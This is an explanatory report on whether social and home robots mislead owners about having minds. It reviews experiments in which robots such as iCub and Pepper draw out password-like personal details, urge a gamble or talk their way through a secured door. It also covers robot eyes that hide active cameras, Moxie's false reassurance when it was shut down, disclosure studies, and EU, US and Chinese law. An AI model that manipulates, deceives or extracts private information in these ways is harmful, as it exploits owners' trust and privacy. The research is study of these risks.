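Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell, who studied home robots including Jibo and Kuri, think cuteness can help companies collect data. They argued in The Conversation in 2017 that robots without limbs or speech look weak and in need of protection, so owners feel in charge of them and adopt into the family a device with cameras and an internet connection. They draw on the media scholar Luke Stark, who argues that the more warmly people feel about a device, the less they guard their privacy around it. They later called cuteness a "dark pattern", a term for designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make.

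Their evidence that companies do this deliberately is weak. They say that engineers could have built a home robot that does everything, and infer that makers limited these robots on purpose. But nobody could build such a robot in 2017, and leaving off the arms makes a robot cheaper and safer. Cuteness could still lower an owner's guard, whatever the maker's reasons for it. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026), makes a simpler point about cute home robots. He writes that the trouble with any technology in the home is that "someone else designed and controls it".

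Con artists often collect details about a person, win their trust and then exploit it. *Robot Social Engineering* uses its title as a term for robots that use their social abilities to manipulate people in the same way. In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) had iCub, a childlike humanoid robot, try all three steps on 61 Italian adults. iCub began with small talk, asking for their date of birth, boss's name, pet's name and Facebook username, among other things. Many of the questions resembled those that websites and banks ask when someone has forgotten a password. According to Aroyo's thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, 92 per cent of participants answered every question.

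They then had 20 minutes to find five hidden eggs for a prize of €7.50, and iCub gave accurate hints to anyone who asked. The 37 people who succeeded got an unexpected offer to double their money by finding one more egg, or lose it all if they failed. iCub told them they should give it a try, and all 37 did. Only 16 found the egg. Everyone actually received €15, but under the stated rules the group would have averaged about €6.50 each, a euro less than if they had all stopped. Afterwards, 23 of the 37 said that iCub had influenced their decision.

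The experiment had no comparison group in which a person or a tablet asked the same questions, or in which the robot gave bad hints before making its offer. Participants found the questions fairly unintrusive and said they would have given a person much the same answers. They may have gambled because the game was fun and €7.50 is not much to lose. So the experiment shows that a robot can collect private details and encourage a gamble, but it can't show that iCub's face or voice helped.

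Five participants said they had felt more open with iCub because a machine can't have ulterior motives. The robot had none, but the experimenter controlling the timing of its questions did. An owner who reasons the same way about Pip overlooks the company that receives her answers. Among participants who lost the gamble, won it or never finished the hunt, only those who lost liked iCub significantly more afterwards than before.

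*Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate* (Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues, 2020) shows how a robot can lead up to such questions. A hidden operator spoke through the humanoid robot Pepper, which told one person that it would love to cycle but had no legs. It then asked whether they had a car, which model, and whether it was their first. The answers soon revealed the person's age, date of birth and birthplace. The operator obtained about one personal detail a minute, though from only five people. The paper also cites earlier research in which children aged four to six readily told a robot a secret they had been asked to keep.

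In another of their trials, Pepper asked staff to let it through a secured door. They did so in 40 per cent of 20 encounters, and in all of about a dozen more when Pepper was carrying a pizza. It was the same robot with the same face, so the apparent delivery job seems to have made the difference, though staff may also have been unusually helpful because it was lunchtime and they were hungry.

Families can have trouble keeping information from a robot designed for conversation. Mozilla's *Moxie Robot* points out that Embodied, which made the children's robot Moxie, asked parents in its privacy policy to teach their children never to give out personal information without permission. A six-year-old would find this hard, because telling a friend about her day usually involves mentioning who was there.

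Companies can also collect data without using these cues. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a case against Apitor, a Chinese maker of robot toys, alleging that its app had let another company collect children's locations without their parents' consent. The alleged collection happened through the app, so it didn't depend on the robot having a face or on children confiding in it.

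### Robots that can tailor what they say

NAO made the same plea to everyone, but a robot with a language model can tailor its words to a particular owner. Vonschallen and colleagues propose that such a robot's persuasiveness depends on the information it has about itself, its user and the situation. They cite research showing that messages were more persuasive when a language model adapted them to the reader's personality or politics. In another study, models given people's demographics and their worries about risk were better at changing their views on genetically modified food.

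Most of this research concerns text on a screen, and the model that Vonschallen and colleagues built from it has had only a preliminary test. But home robots are well placed to gather such knowledge about their owners. If Pip has stored its owner's remark that she feels lonely on Sundays, its program could use it to suggest that she phone her sister that day or to offer her a premium subscription. A company can't script every sentence a language model produces, but it decides which memories the model can access and what instructions it receives.

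A robot can also persuade people by sounding sure of itself. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025), in *Sense and Sensibility*, had 40 Swedish high-school students discuss eight true-or-false questions about electric circuits with an autonomous robot, which argued for the right answer to six and the wrong answer to two. Seventy-five per cent of the students did better than their earlier test results predicted when the robot was right, and worse than predicted when it was wrong. Students with more experience of language models were more likely to follow the robot's advice.

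On some questions the robot acted certain, with wide eyes, a steady gaze and faster speech, and on others uncertain, with pauses and tilts of the head. Students agreed with it 94.4 per cent of the time when it seemed certain, 82.6 per cent when it seemed neutral and 71.4 per cent when it seemed uncertain. However, the robot was right whenever it acted certain or uncertain, so many of the students who agreed may have already known the answer. It always looked neutral when it argued for a wrong answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a company could mislead owners by making a robot look certain.

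It is also unclear whether emotional appeals work better than good arguments. González-Oliveras and colleagues cite a review of 54 studies of persuasion by robots, only one of which even partly tested structured argument. Most looked at emotion, assertiveness and similar strategies. Some of that research found that clumsy emotional appeals, like excessive assertiveness, can make people trust the robot less. An owner might soon stop using a robot that begged for money every day.

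### Eyes that hide the camera

People look at one another's eyes to judge what others can see. Someone who wants to change clothes or open a bank statement can wait until a visitor looks away. A robot can disrupt this way of managing boundaries. *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017) calls this kind of difficulty a boundary management problem and distinguishes it from problems with stored data and social relationships. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, describes an example of theirs in which a robot's eyes appear to look away from a person while a hidden camera keeps recording.

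Pip could mislead its owner even with all its parts working. Its camera might be in its nose, and a designer could make its displayed eyes close at night to suggest sleep while the camera stayed on to watch for burglars. The owner would have good reason to want the camera on but would still get a false impression of when it was recording. A robot can also have senses that its face doesn't suggest, such as infrared night vision. According to Mondaq, a legal analysis website, a current home humanoid can collect continuous video of every room it enters, as well as sound.

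Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger call such designs dishonest anthropomorphism, and in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* they classify its forms and the harms each can cause. They worry that people respond to humanlike features automatically, before thinking about what the machine can do. The letter experiment with NAO offers a little support, since blocking the robot's view weakened its effect on where people looked by four milliseconds. That difference is far too small to show that a woman would undress in front of a robot because its eyes were shut. Kaminski's example is also a possible design, not a product that was found to be spying on people.

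Danaher thinks hidden sensing is worse than a false show of feeling. He separates three kinds of robotic deception. A robot may mislead its owner about the outside world, for instance by telling her that a sale ends tonight when it doesn't. It may suggest an inner state that it lacks, for instance by purring as if it felt pleasure. Or it may conceal an ability that it has, for instance by closing its eyes while its camera still works. Danaher regards the last kind as a form of betrayal, because the robot's apparent loyalty to its owner hides someone else's purposes. He doesn't think the purr is usually a serious deception, because he believes people should decide how to treat a robot by its outward behaviour.

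Sherry Turkle, a sociologist whom Danaher discusses, disagrees about the purr, arguing that simulated affection misleads people into thinking a relationship is mutual. The two views are closer in practice than they sound, because a purr that only pleases an owner does her little obvious harm, but once the company uses it to sell her something or keep her talking, it too hides the company's purpose.

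Telling an owner that the robot has a camera may not be enough to protect her. In *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a study of a chat assistant, Borges and Gill point out that accepting an AI's presence does not mean agreeing to what it does with one's messages. Similarly, a guest may be happy to have Pip in the living room without realising that it stores what she says.

### When the company switches the robot off

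Many talking robots depend on the maker's servers, so an owner can lose the companion while its body still works. In March 2019, about 18 months after its launch, the jointed tabletop robot Jibo told its owners that its servers would go offline. It thanked them for having it around and performed a last dance. *Goodnight, Sweet Bot* reprints a letter to Jibo from a child called Maddy, who wrote, "If I had enough money you and your company would be saved."

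Moxie, a $799 robot for children aged five to ten, met a similar end. It used an online language model for conversation. In late 2024, four years after the robot's release, its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing because it had run out of money. Popular Science describes videos of children crying as they said goodbye. One adult owner asked Moxie whether she should keep it on her shelf once it was off. Moxie said that would be nice, because they could keep chatting. The robot couldn't chat without the servers, so its reply gave her false hope while she was trying to say goodbye.

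Embodied sent families a letter to help them explain the news to children, according to Aftermath, which first reported the closure. HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss* reports that most buyers would get no refund. Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026) examined the company's announcements and owners' online reactions, and found that the company missed opportunities to prepare families for the robot's last days. They point out that makers of social robots often plan the first meeting with great care but give the last one much less thought.

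The distress is well documented, but its extent is unclear because families film and share the most dramatic moments, and the videos don't show how many children cried or how they felt a month later. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) compares grief over lost artificial companions to bereavement. It describes these losses as separations with no warning or possibility of reunion, for which mourners get little sympathy. Jibo and Moxie don't fit that description completely, because their owners had some warning and Embodied later released software that lets technically capable owners run Moxie from a computer at home.

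None of this shows that Embodied manipulated anyone. Its chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, blamed an investor who failed to provide money at the last minute. But he also said some parents had proposed subscription fees "far above" anything the company had considered. These parents may have valued the help Moxie gave their children, apart from any attachment. Either way, a financially sound company with equally devoted customers could raise its price and expect many to pay, because a child would experience cancellation as losing a friend.

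A richer company can at least refund buyers when it ends support for a robot. Amazon did this in 2024 for a $2,349.99 version of its wheeled robot Astro, and also offered a $300 credit, Popular Science reports. *It was Tragic* (2025) describes research that found some Japanese companies update owners on their robot's "treatment" during repairs and offer a funeral if it can't be fixed. A funeral may comfort an owner, but it also reinforces the idea that something has died, and a company could charge for it.

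People disagree about what a failing company owes its customers. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, asked 72 Americans about Moxie's closure. Some participants thought it unrealistic to expect a bankrupt firm to keep paying for servers. Others said that a child so attached to a robot had an unhealthy dependency, or that losing it could teach resilience. *I don't Want You to Die* divides the responsibility among the company, its developers and marketers, parents and government.

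## Does telling people it is only a machine correct the impression?

A company that wants to avoid misleading customers about its robot could disclose four things, each of which would correct a different mistake.

| What the owner learns | Example for Pip | Mistake it could correct |
|---|---|---|
| It is a machine | "Pip is a robot, not an animal" | That Pip is alive and needs feeding |
| What it can't do | "Pip can't detect a fall, and it doesn't miss you" | That it understands, notices or feels more than it does |
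| A person may be operating it | "One of our staff is steering Pip at the moment" | That the operator's understanding or sympathy is Pip's own |
| What it records | "Pip's camera stays on when its eyes close" | That it can't see with its eyes shut, or that it keeps secrets |

Most adults already know that a robot is a machine, so telling them gives them no new information. Aibo's owners knew it was a machine, and many still credited it with mental states. Being told would matter more to someone with dementia who mistakes a robot cat for a real one.

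### Telling children what a robot lacks

Early attempts to correct children's impressions mostly failed. *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which researchers explained a robot's technology to children and let them control it, but the children still felt it was a companion. In another, children saw someone program a robot and still said it had feelings and free will. In a third, children gave similar answers about a robot's mind whether the researchers had introduced it as a machine or as a friend.

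Van Straten's team suspected that these explanations had addressed the wrong belief. Children can accept that people built a robot and that it isn't alive, but still think it has a mind. Telling them about its motors doesn't contradict that belief, but telling them it can't think or feel does.

To test this, the team had 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine each spend about 12 minutes with the robot NAO, which chatted, mimed sports for them to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. She explained to half of the children what NAO lacked, for instance that it had no favourite colour and didn't care if it lost a game. She talked to the others about things like dragons and football, using almost the same number of words. NAO said exactly the same things to both groups.

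She also gave demonstrations. When NAO asked whether a child preferred fries or pancakes, she suggested the child answer "pizza", and NAO couldn't respond properly. Later she turned it to face the other way, and it kept talking with nobody in front of it.

Another researcher then interviewed the children. The effect sizes below follow from the published statistics.

| What children rated, from 1 to 5 | Unrelated remarks | Told what NAO lacks | Difference (d) |
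|---|---|---|---|
| NAO thinks, chooses and has emotions | 3.53 | 1.60 | 2.97 |
| NAO is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | 1.35 |
| NAO is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 | 1.18 |
| I can trust NAO | 4.33 | 3.89 | 0.58 |
| It felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 | 0.37 |
| NAO is my friend | 3.89 | 3.75 | 0.20, not significant |

The effect in the first row is very large, but the questions closely matched what the experimenter had said. She told children that robots can't think on their own, and the interviewer asked whether NAO could think for itself, so some children may have just repeated the lesson. The team had foreseen this problem and also asked children for a more general judgement, by having them place NAO on a nine-step line from a picture of people to a picture of a machine. The average moved towards the machine, from 5.03 to 6.00 (d = 0.57), but even after 14 explanations it was closer to the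 middle of the line than to the machine.

Trust here meant believing that NAO was honest and could keep a secret, so the lower score doesn't show that children became better at judging its abilities. The experimenter also hadn't mentioned recording. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that some children may have felt NAO was withholding the facts that she kept supplying.

In her later thesis, *Children and robots* (University of Amsterdam, 2021), van Straten concluded that children may see a robot as a potential friend whatever they know about its limits. If so, she says, makers could offer children the benefits of a friendly robot without deceiving them.

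Her team's next result makes that less certain. In *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged eight to ten met a robot that either told them it was a machine without human psychological capacities or didn't mention it. Those who were told felt less close to the robot and trusted it less. Perhaps hearing this from the robot is more off-putting than hearing it from an adult. But the 2020 experiment could also have missed a small drop in closeness. If the true effect was 0.20 standard deviations, that experiment, with 72 children in each group, had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

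A maker couldn't reuse the 2020 script today, because parts of it would be false. The experimenter said that robots can say only what is already in their computer, but a robot pet with a current language model could chat about pizza for an hour. To be accurate, a maker has to describe what its own robot can't do and revise that description when the software changes.

### Telling people who is in control

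An assistant in the same room was secretly controlling NAO while the experimenter explained its limits, and the children found out only at the end of the study. For *The wizard and I* (2022), van Straten's team had 168 children aged seven to ten meet NAO once, with the remote control either revealed or hidden. Children who knew about the remote control thought NAO was less autonomous and less humanlike. They didn't rate it as any less alive, and they felt just as close to it, trusted it as much and had as strong a sense of company.

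That pattern makes sense. Learning that a person operated the robot should lower a child's opinion of what it does by itself, but it doesn't give the child a reason to feel less accompanied, since a person really was involved. *Questioning Wizard of Oz* (Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues, 2022) mentions an earlier experiment in which children rated a robot as less intelligent after learning that somebody had controlled it.

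Adults may not believe a robot that says it is only a machine. Nasir and colleagues had 29 adults at a Swiss university play Connect 4 with a small humanoid robot as their partner and a computer as their opponent. A hidden person always operated the robot. Before the game, the robot told some players that a person was operating it, told others that it was autonomous, and told the rest nothing about who controlled it. Afterwards, players judged who had been in control.

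| What the robot said | Thought it autonomous | Unsure | Thought a person controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am being controlled by a human" | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| "I am a fully autonomous machine" | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Nothing | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Only 3 of the 11 people who heard the truth leaned towards believing it. Nasir and colleagues suggest that players stuck to what they already believed about robots, but they didn't ask about those beliefs beforehand. The robot's statement also simplified the truth. The operator got the suggested moves from a computer program, so a player who thought software was choosing the moves was largely right.

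Ratings of the robot's likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness didn't differ significantly between the groups, though with about ten people in each, only a very large difference would have shown up. But when the robot asked players to prove that they were human, some made more effort if it had claimed to be autonomous than if it had admitted to having an operator.

A human operator may control a home robot during one chore but not the next, so an owner can't learn from the manual whether she is seeing the operator's understanding or the robot's. She needs to know at the time, ideally from a source she finds more believable than the robot's own voice.

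### Explaining decisions to adults

Experiments on "transparency" with adults often concern a robot's reasons rather than whether it has a mind. In *Here's Looking at You, Robot*, people debated with a robot whether to push someone off a footbridge to save others. When a screen showed additional information, people rated the robot as more competent, but their ratings of its warmth and mind were no different.

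Zhong, Fraile and colleagues, in *A case study in designing trustworthy interactions*, found a similar result in an online study of a robot that gave medical recommendations. Transparency made the robot more effective without making it seem less humanlike, but people still understood little about how it reached its decisions.

Explanations can still be useful. *Transparency in HRI* (2021) studied a robot that sometimes made errors when assessing suspected Covid patients arriving at a hospital. People made better-informed decisions about their health when the interaction was more transparent, and the effect of errors on their trust also depended on transparency. *Robot transparency and employee's acceptance* (2025) found that workers accepted transparent robots more readily, apparently because they had more reason to think the robots reliable, not because they felt more warmly towards them.

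These results concern hospital and workplace robots, and none of them shows that transparency makes people less likely to overestimate what a robot understands or feels. Pip's maker could truthfully advertise it as transparent because it explains each suggestion, even if its owner still believed it missed her.

### Why a true statement may not undo a cue

Pip's owner may read once that the robot has no feelings, then hear it purr 40 times a day. Disclosure's failure may be explained by how much more often people encounter the cue than the statement. If so, repeating the statement should help.

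People may also know that a robot is only a machine and still respond to its eyes. Those who had just steered NAO's head with a keyboard still tended to smile when it faced them. If so, even constant reminders that Pip is a machine would change what an owner says about it more than how she feels when it looks at her.

The 2020 experiment fits the second explanation fairly well. Disclosure had its largest effects on children's judgements of what NAO was and could do, a much smaller effect on whether being with the robot felt like being with a person, and no clear effect on friendship. Openly controlling the robot by remote also changed children's judgements about it without changing their sense of company.

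But feelings aren't independent of beliefs. In *Transparent robots*, children did feel less close to the robot, and the statistical analysis linked this to their seeing it as less humanlike. The link can't prove which came first, since a child who felt rebuffed might also have rated the robot as less humanlike. Still, we would expect such a link if changing a belief can eventually change a feeling.

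There is less evidence on whether repeating an explanation helps. Fourteen interruptions succeeded where earlier, briefer explanations had failed, but they also covered different things and came with demonstrations. To test repetition alone, researchers would have to give every group the same explanation and vary how often each group heard it. The experiments in which humanlike descriptions had almost no effect don't answer the question either, because they added a story about a robot and didn't try to correct one.

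The Connect 4 players suggest a simpler reason for failure. People may not believe the statement. Van Straten's team had a person give the 2020 explanations partly because she would be more credible than the robot. They also worried that a robot describing its own limits would seem self-aware. A robot that says "I have no feelings" could therefore reinforce the impression that the statement is meant to correct.

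One meeting with a robot can't show whether an impression returns after months of living with it. Chatbots offer only a weak hint. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, recalled in 1976 that his secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet she asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. She surely knew it was a program. But she may just have wanted privacy while she typed something personal, which requires no false belief about a computer.

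Frequent reminders could also hurt. Someone who lives alone and enjoys pretending that Pip is glad to see her gains little from hearing every evening that it isn't. A resident with dementia who forgets the explanation might be disappointed again each time a nurse repeats it. Van Straten and colleagues measured closeness and trust but not distress, so a care home can't use their results to decide how often to remind people, or whether to do it at all when nobody is making a harmful decision.

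### Showing instead of telling

A robot can be designed to show its owner something when she needs to know it. If a maker wires a small light into the power supply of Pip's camera, the light comes on whenever the camera does, and no software can turn it off separately. The owner can then see that the camera is on without having to remember a privacy policy. But she can't learn anything from the light about the microphones or where the video goes, and she may stop noticing it after a week.

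A better design might make the misleading cue accurate. Pip's displayed eyes could close only when a shutter covers the lens, so an owner who assumes closed eyes mean "it can't see me" would be right.

Children can also learn by working the machine themselves. In MIT Media Lab's *Making new robot friends*, a researcher describes speaking through a robot called Mox at a preschool, then showing the children its motors and remote controls. All of them tried triggering its facial expressions. A child who makes a robot smile by pressing a button has good reason to doubt that the smile shows happiness, but this was a pilot session and the account includes no measure of what the children concluded. The pizza question and the turned-around robot in the 2020 experiment worked in a similar way, but they were combined with spoken explanations, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

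Some designs meant to make robots "transparent" may instead strengthen the impression that they have minds. A robot that looks at a cup before reaching for it lets people predict its next move, which is useful in a kitchen, but it also looks as if it wants the cup. In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, Páez worries that developers who try to make it easier to see robots as having minds are giving up on helping people understand them.

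Limiting a robot's vocabulary has a similar drawback. If Pip could say only ten words, its owner would probably not ask it for medical advice. But she might see just as much feeling in it, since people readily hear hunger or pain in a robot cat's meow. And if Pip still had a microphone and a language model, its small vocabulary would hide how much it could understand, so she might discuss her bank balance in front of it as she would in front of a cat.

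## What do present laws and standards require?

In December 2026, a company selling Pip in Europe, the United States and China has to tell many of Pip's owners that they are dealing with an AI. But none of the main laws on AI, toys or consumer protection in these places sets rules for what eyes Pip may have, how it may move or when it may purr. The newest laws deal mostly with conversation, and several apply to Pip only because it talks. Some voluntary standards cover a robot's looks and behaviour, but no authority enforces them.

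### The European duty to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required makers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people learn, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots and robotic companion pets among the systems covered. The interaction can be physical, so the duty could apply even to a robot that responds only to stroking.

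However, the duty applies only to AI, and the Commission excludes simple automated responses that follow fixed rules. It may therefore not cover a battery-powered cat that purrs whenever someone presses a sensor, although some people with dementia have mistaken such cats for living animals.

There is also an exception for cases where, given the circumstances, it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission would limit this exception to cases that leave an average member of the audience with almost no doubt, and the audience includes anyone reasonably likely to meet the robot, not only the intended buyers. A broader reading would exempt nearly every robot pet, because most adults can see that they are looking at a machine.

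The exception is easier to claim for a robot with visible mechanical parts than for one that closely imitates a living thing. The maker can't rely on it if the users include children, older people or people with cognitive disabilities for whom the robot's nature is less obvious. In the Commission's examples, a robot pet that looks very much like the real animal must come with a disclosure, but AI that only helps to run a home appliance need not. A robot vacuum cleaner presumably counts as an appliance, even if its owner has named it and calls it "he".

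Most robot pets fall between these examples. Aibo is visibly mechanical, so it might qualify for the exception on appearance alone. But children and older people are likely to encounter robot pets, so a cautious maker would disclose anyway.

The Commission says that a notice buried in the terms and conditions doesn't count as telling people, nor does a distinctive tone by itself or a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models). A robot that may meet children needs a notice that children can understand. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders where users are vulnerable or may become attached, citing AI companions as an example. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when somebody asks or seems confused. If a care-home resident asked Pip what it would like for dinner, Pip would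 presumably have to explain that it is an AI.

Article 50(1) requires a company to disclose that a robot is a machine, but not what it can't do, who operates it or what it records. Pip could announce that it is an AI and whimper for company five minutes later, and its maker wouldn't have to add that Pip doesn't miss anyone or that it can't detect a fall. The maker also wouldn't have to say when a human operator has taken over, because the duty only concerns people who unknowingly deal with an AI.

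Other European laws fill some of these gaps. Data protection law requires companies to tell people what personal data they collect. Consumer law forbids misleading claims about a product's main characteristics, whether or not its use of AI is obvious. A maker that falsely advertised Pip as a fall detector would break the law, even if Pip clearly told users it was a machine.

In its guidelines on the EU AI Act, the European Commission says Article 50(1) is meant to prevent overreliance and help people calibrate their trust. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* explains that they are meant to shape how national market surveillance authorities enforce the rules. Those authorities can fine a company that breaches Article 50 up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover,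 whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

The EU changed several of the Act's dates in July 2026, through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but it did not postpone the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. In Article 50, it moved only the deadline for adding machine-readable marks to synthetic text, sound and images. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), makers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December to add them. Software can detect these marks, but an owner listening to Pip would not notice them.

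Article 50(3) of the EU AI Act requires anyone who professionally uses a system that recognises emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, to tell the people exposed to it. A care home would have this duty if its robot read residents' moods from their faces. The Act exempts purely personal use, so a family with the same robot at home would not have to tell visitors, who might never find out that it was reading their moods.

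### European rules on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some uses of AI. One ban covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Another covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply to physical robots and are not limited to words, so a whimper or a pleading look could be part of a banned technique. A system that complies with the disclosure rules in Article 50 can still be illegal under Article 5.

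Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. If Pip whimpered until its owner bought a digital treat for two euros, the harm would probably be too small. If it led a man with dementia to spend his savings on treats, the case for applying the bans would be much stronger. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission gives the example of an AI toy that keeps children playing by rewarding them for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. The harm in that example is physical injury, which is easier to prove than an unhealthy attachment.

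The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, the Omnibus also banned AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent, and AI that generates child abuse material. These two bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and do not concern robot pets.

### European rules on toys and machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) on toy safety covers products designed or intended for children under 14 to play with, even if they have other uses. A product meets this definition if a parent could reasonably assume, from its functions, size and characteristics, that it is meant for children. A furry robot advertised to lonely adults might therefore still count as a toy.

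The regulation contains a general rule that toys must not endanger health or safety, but its detailed requirements concern hazards such as chemicals, flammability and choking. It leaves hazards that come from AI to the AI Act and sets no particular requirements for them. Makers must assess a toy's risks before selling it, and for AI toys they must take account of children's particular vulnerabilities. An introductory passage says the assessment should include risks to mental health "where appropriate". In its press release *Toy safety*, the European Parliament went a little further, saying that manufacturers should ensure, where appropriate, that digital toys don't pose such risks.

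A maker might therefore have to consider whether a robot that cries when a child leaves could distress the child. The regulation sets no threshold for distress, and it doesn't restrict crying, eyes or fur as such. It entered into force on 1 January 2026, but according to PTAC, Latvia's consumer protection authority, it won't fully apply to toys until 1 August 2030. Until then, the 2009 toy directive applies, according to Eduverse's *Toy Safety Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2025/2509)*. National market surveillance authorities enforce both laws.

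The AI Act sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, which could include some toys. According to the European Union's toy regulation, these duties apply when AI serves as a safety component in a toy that needs an outside safety assessment. A program that stops a robot's jaw from closing on a finger might qualify, but one that only makes conversation probably wouldn't. The Omnibus has postponed these duties for products such as toys until August 2028.

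The EU's new machinery regulation will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It could apply to a home humanoid with powerful arms, but it excludes many ordinary household appliances, so its reach over small home robots is limited. Unusually, it mentions facial expressions and body movement, and it encourages them. Where relevant, machines whose behaviour changes as they learn must respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or facial expressions, and make clear what they are about to do and why. That should help people stay out of the way of a moving arm, but it may also make the robot seem to have a mind. The regulation also requires makers to reduce psychological stress caused by interacting with a machine, but someone who overestimates a robot may not feel stressed.

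### United States

No federal law in the United States deals specifically with robots that seem to have minds. The closest is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices and applies to all physical products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. When a company aims a product at a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it.

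A false claim that Pip detects 95% of falls would easily fit this definition. A purr would be much harder to challenge, because the FTC would have to show that it amounts to a claim about Pip's feelings, that reasonable buyers believe the claim, and that the belief affects what they do. On-screen eyes that close while the camera keeps recording might be easier to challenge than a purr, because an owner could well act differently if she knew she was still being recorded.

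California and New York have laws on companion chatbots, and the wording of both can cover a chatbot inside a robot. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI that converses in ordinary language, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship | AI that simulates a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue |
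| Exclusion for devices | Some voice-assistant speakers | None specifically |
| Telling users it isn't human | If a reasonable person could be misled, and always for users known to be minors | At the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day |
| Reminders | Every three hours for known minors | Every three hours for everyone |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

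Both laws also require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide.

California's narrow exclusion for devices covers a stand-alone speaker that acts as a voice assistant, but only if it doesn't sustain a relationship with the user and isn't likely to provoke an emotional response. A kitchen speaker that sets timers would qualify, but Pip wouldn't, because its maker designed it to do both.

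California's disclosure rule nevertheless requires very little of Pip's maker when the owner is an adult. It applies if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human, and few people would think that of a furry robot the size of a cat. An owner could believe that Pip loves her without mistaking it for a human. New York requires a notice even when no one would make that mistake, but the notice need only say that the user isn't communicating with a human, which wouldn't correct her belief.

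It is unclear when the three-hour reminders would be due for a robot pet. A chatbot session has a beginning and an end, but a robot pet may sit on the sofa all day, chirping now and then, which makes it hard to tell when three hours of continuous interaction have passed.

In January 2026, the California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 867, which in its original form would have imposed a four-year ban on selling toys with companion chatbots to children under 18. The ban would not have covered a toy with the same eyes and fur but no chatbot.

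### China

China has the most detailed rules on emotional manipulation by AI. Its interim measures on humanlike AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures apply to AI services that simulate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. The measures exclude customer service, work assistants, education and similar services that don't involve such interaction.

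China's interim measures on human-like AI interaction services don't mention robots. The draft (Cyberspace Administration of China, *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见*, 2025) covered "products or services", but the final text covers only services. The measures probably still cover a talking robot, because the conversation its maker supplies through a server is a service. The Chinese lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 2026) discuss children's companion toys as a typical case of emotional AI in a physical body and advise companies that several sets of rules can apply to one product.

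The measures probably don't cover a robot that only behaves like an animal. They concern the imitation of a "natural person", according to the full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They list text, images, sound and video as examples of how a service may offer emotional support, but not touch or movement. They would probably apply to Pip's conversation, but probably not to its purr or its habit of coming when called.

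For services that do fall under them, the measures address several of the ways in which a company could manipulate owners:

- **Goodbyes.** When a user asks to leave, by voice for example, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to prevent it. A talking toy that begged a child not to go would risk breaking this rule.
- **Dependence.** A provider may not flatter users to the point of inducing emotional dependence, or make replacing human contact a goal of the service.
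- **Decisions.** It may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests.
- **Private information.** It may not generate content that draws out personal information, and it must let users delete their past conversations.
- **Closure.** It must tell users in advance if it is going to end the service, or announce the closure promptly if it can't.

Providers must also make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI and not a person. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and repeat that the content comes from an AI if a user seems to be growing dependent. Children under 14 need a parent's consent, and no minor may have a "virtual relative" or "virtual partner". That last rule doesn't prohibit a robot from greeting an adult owner as "Mommy", but it might prohibit a company from selling a robot to a child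 as a little brother.

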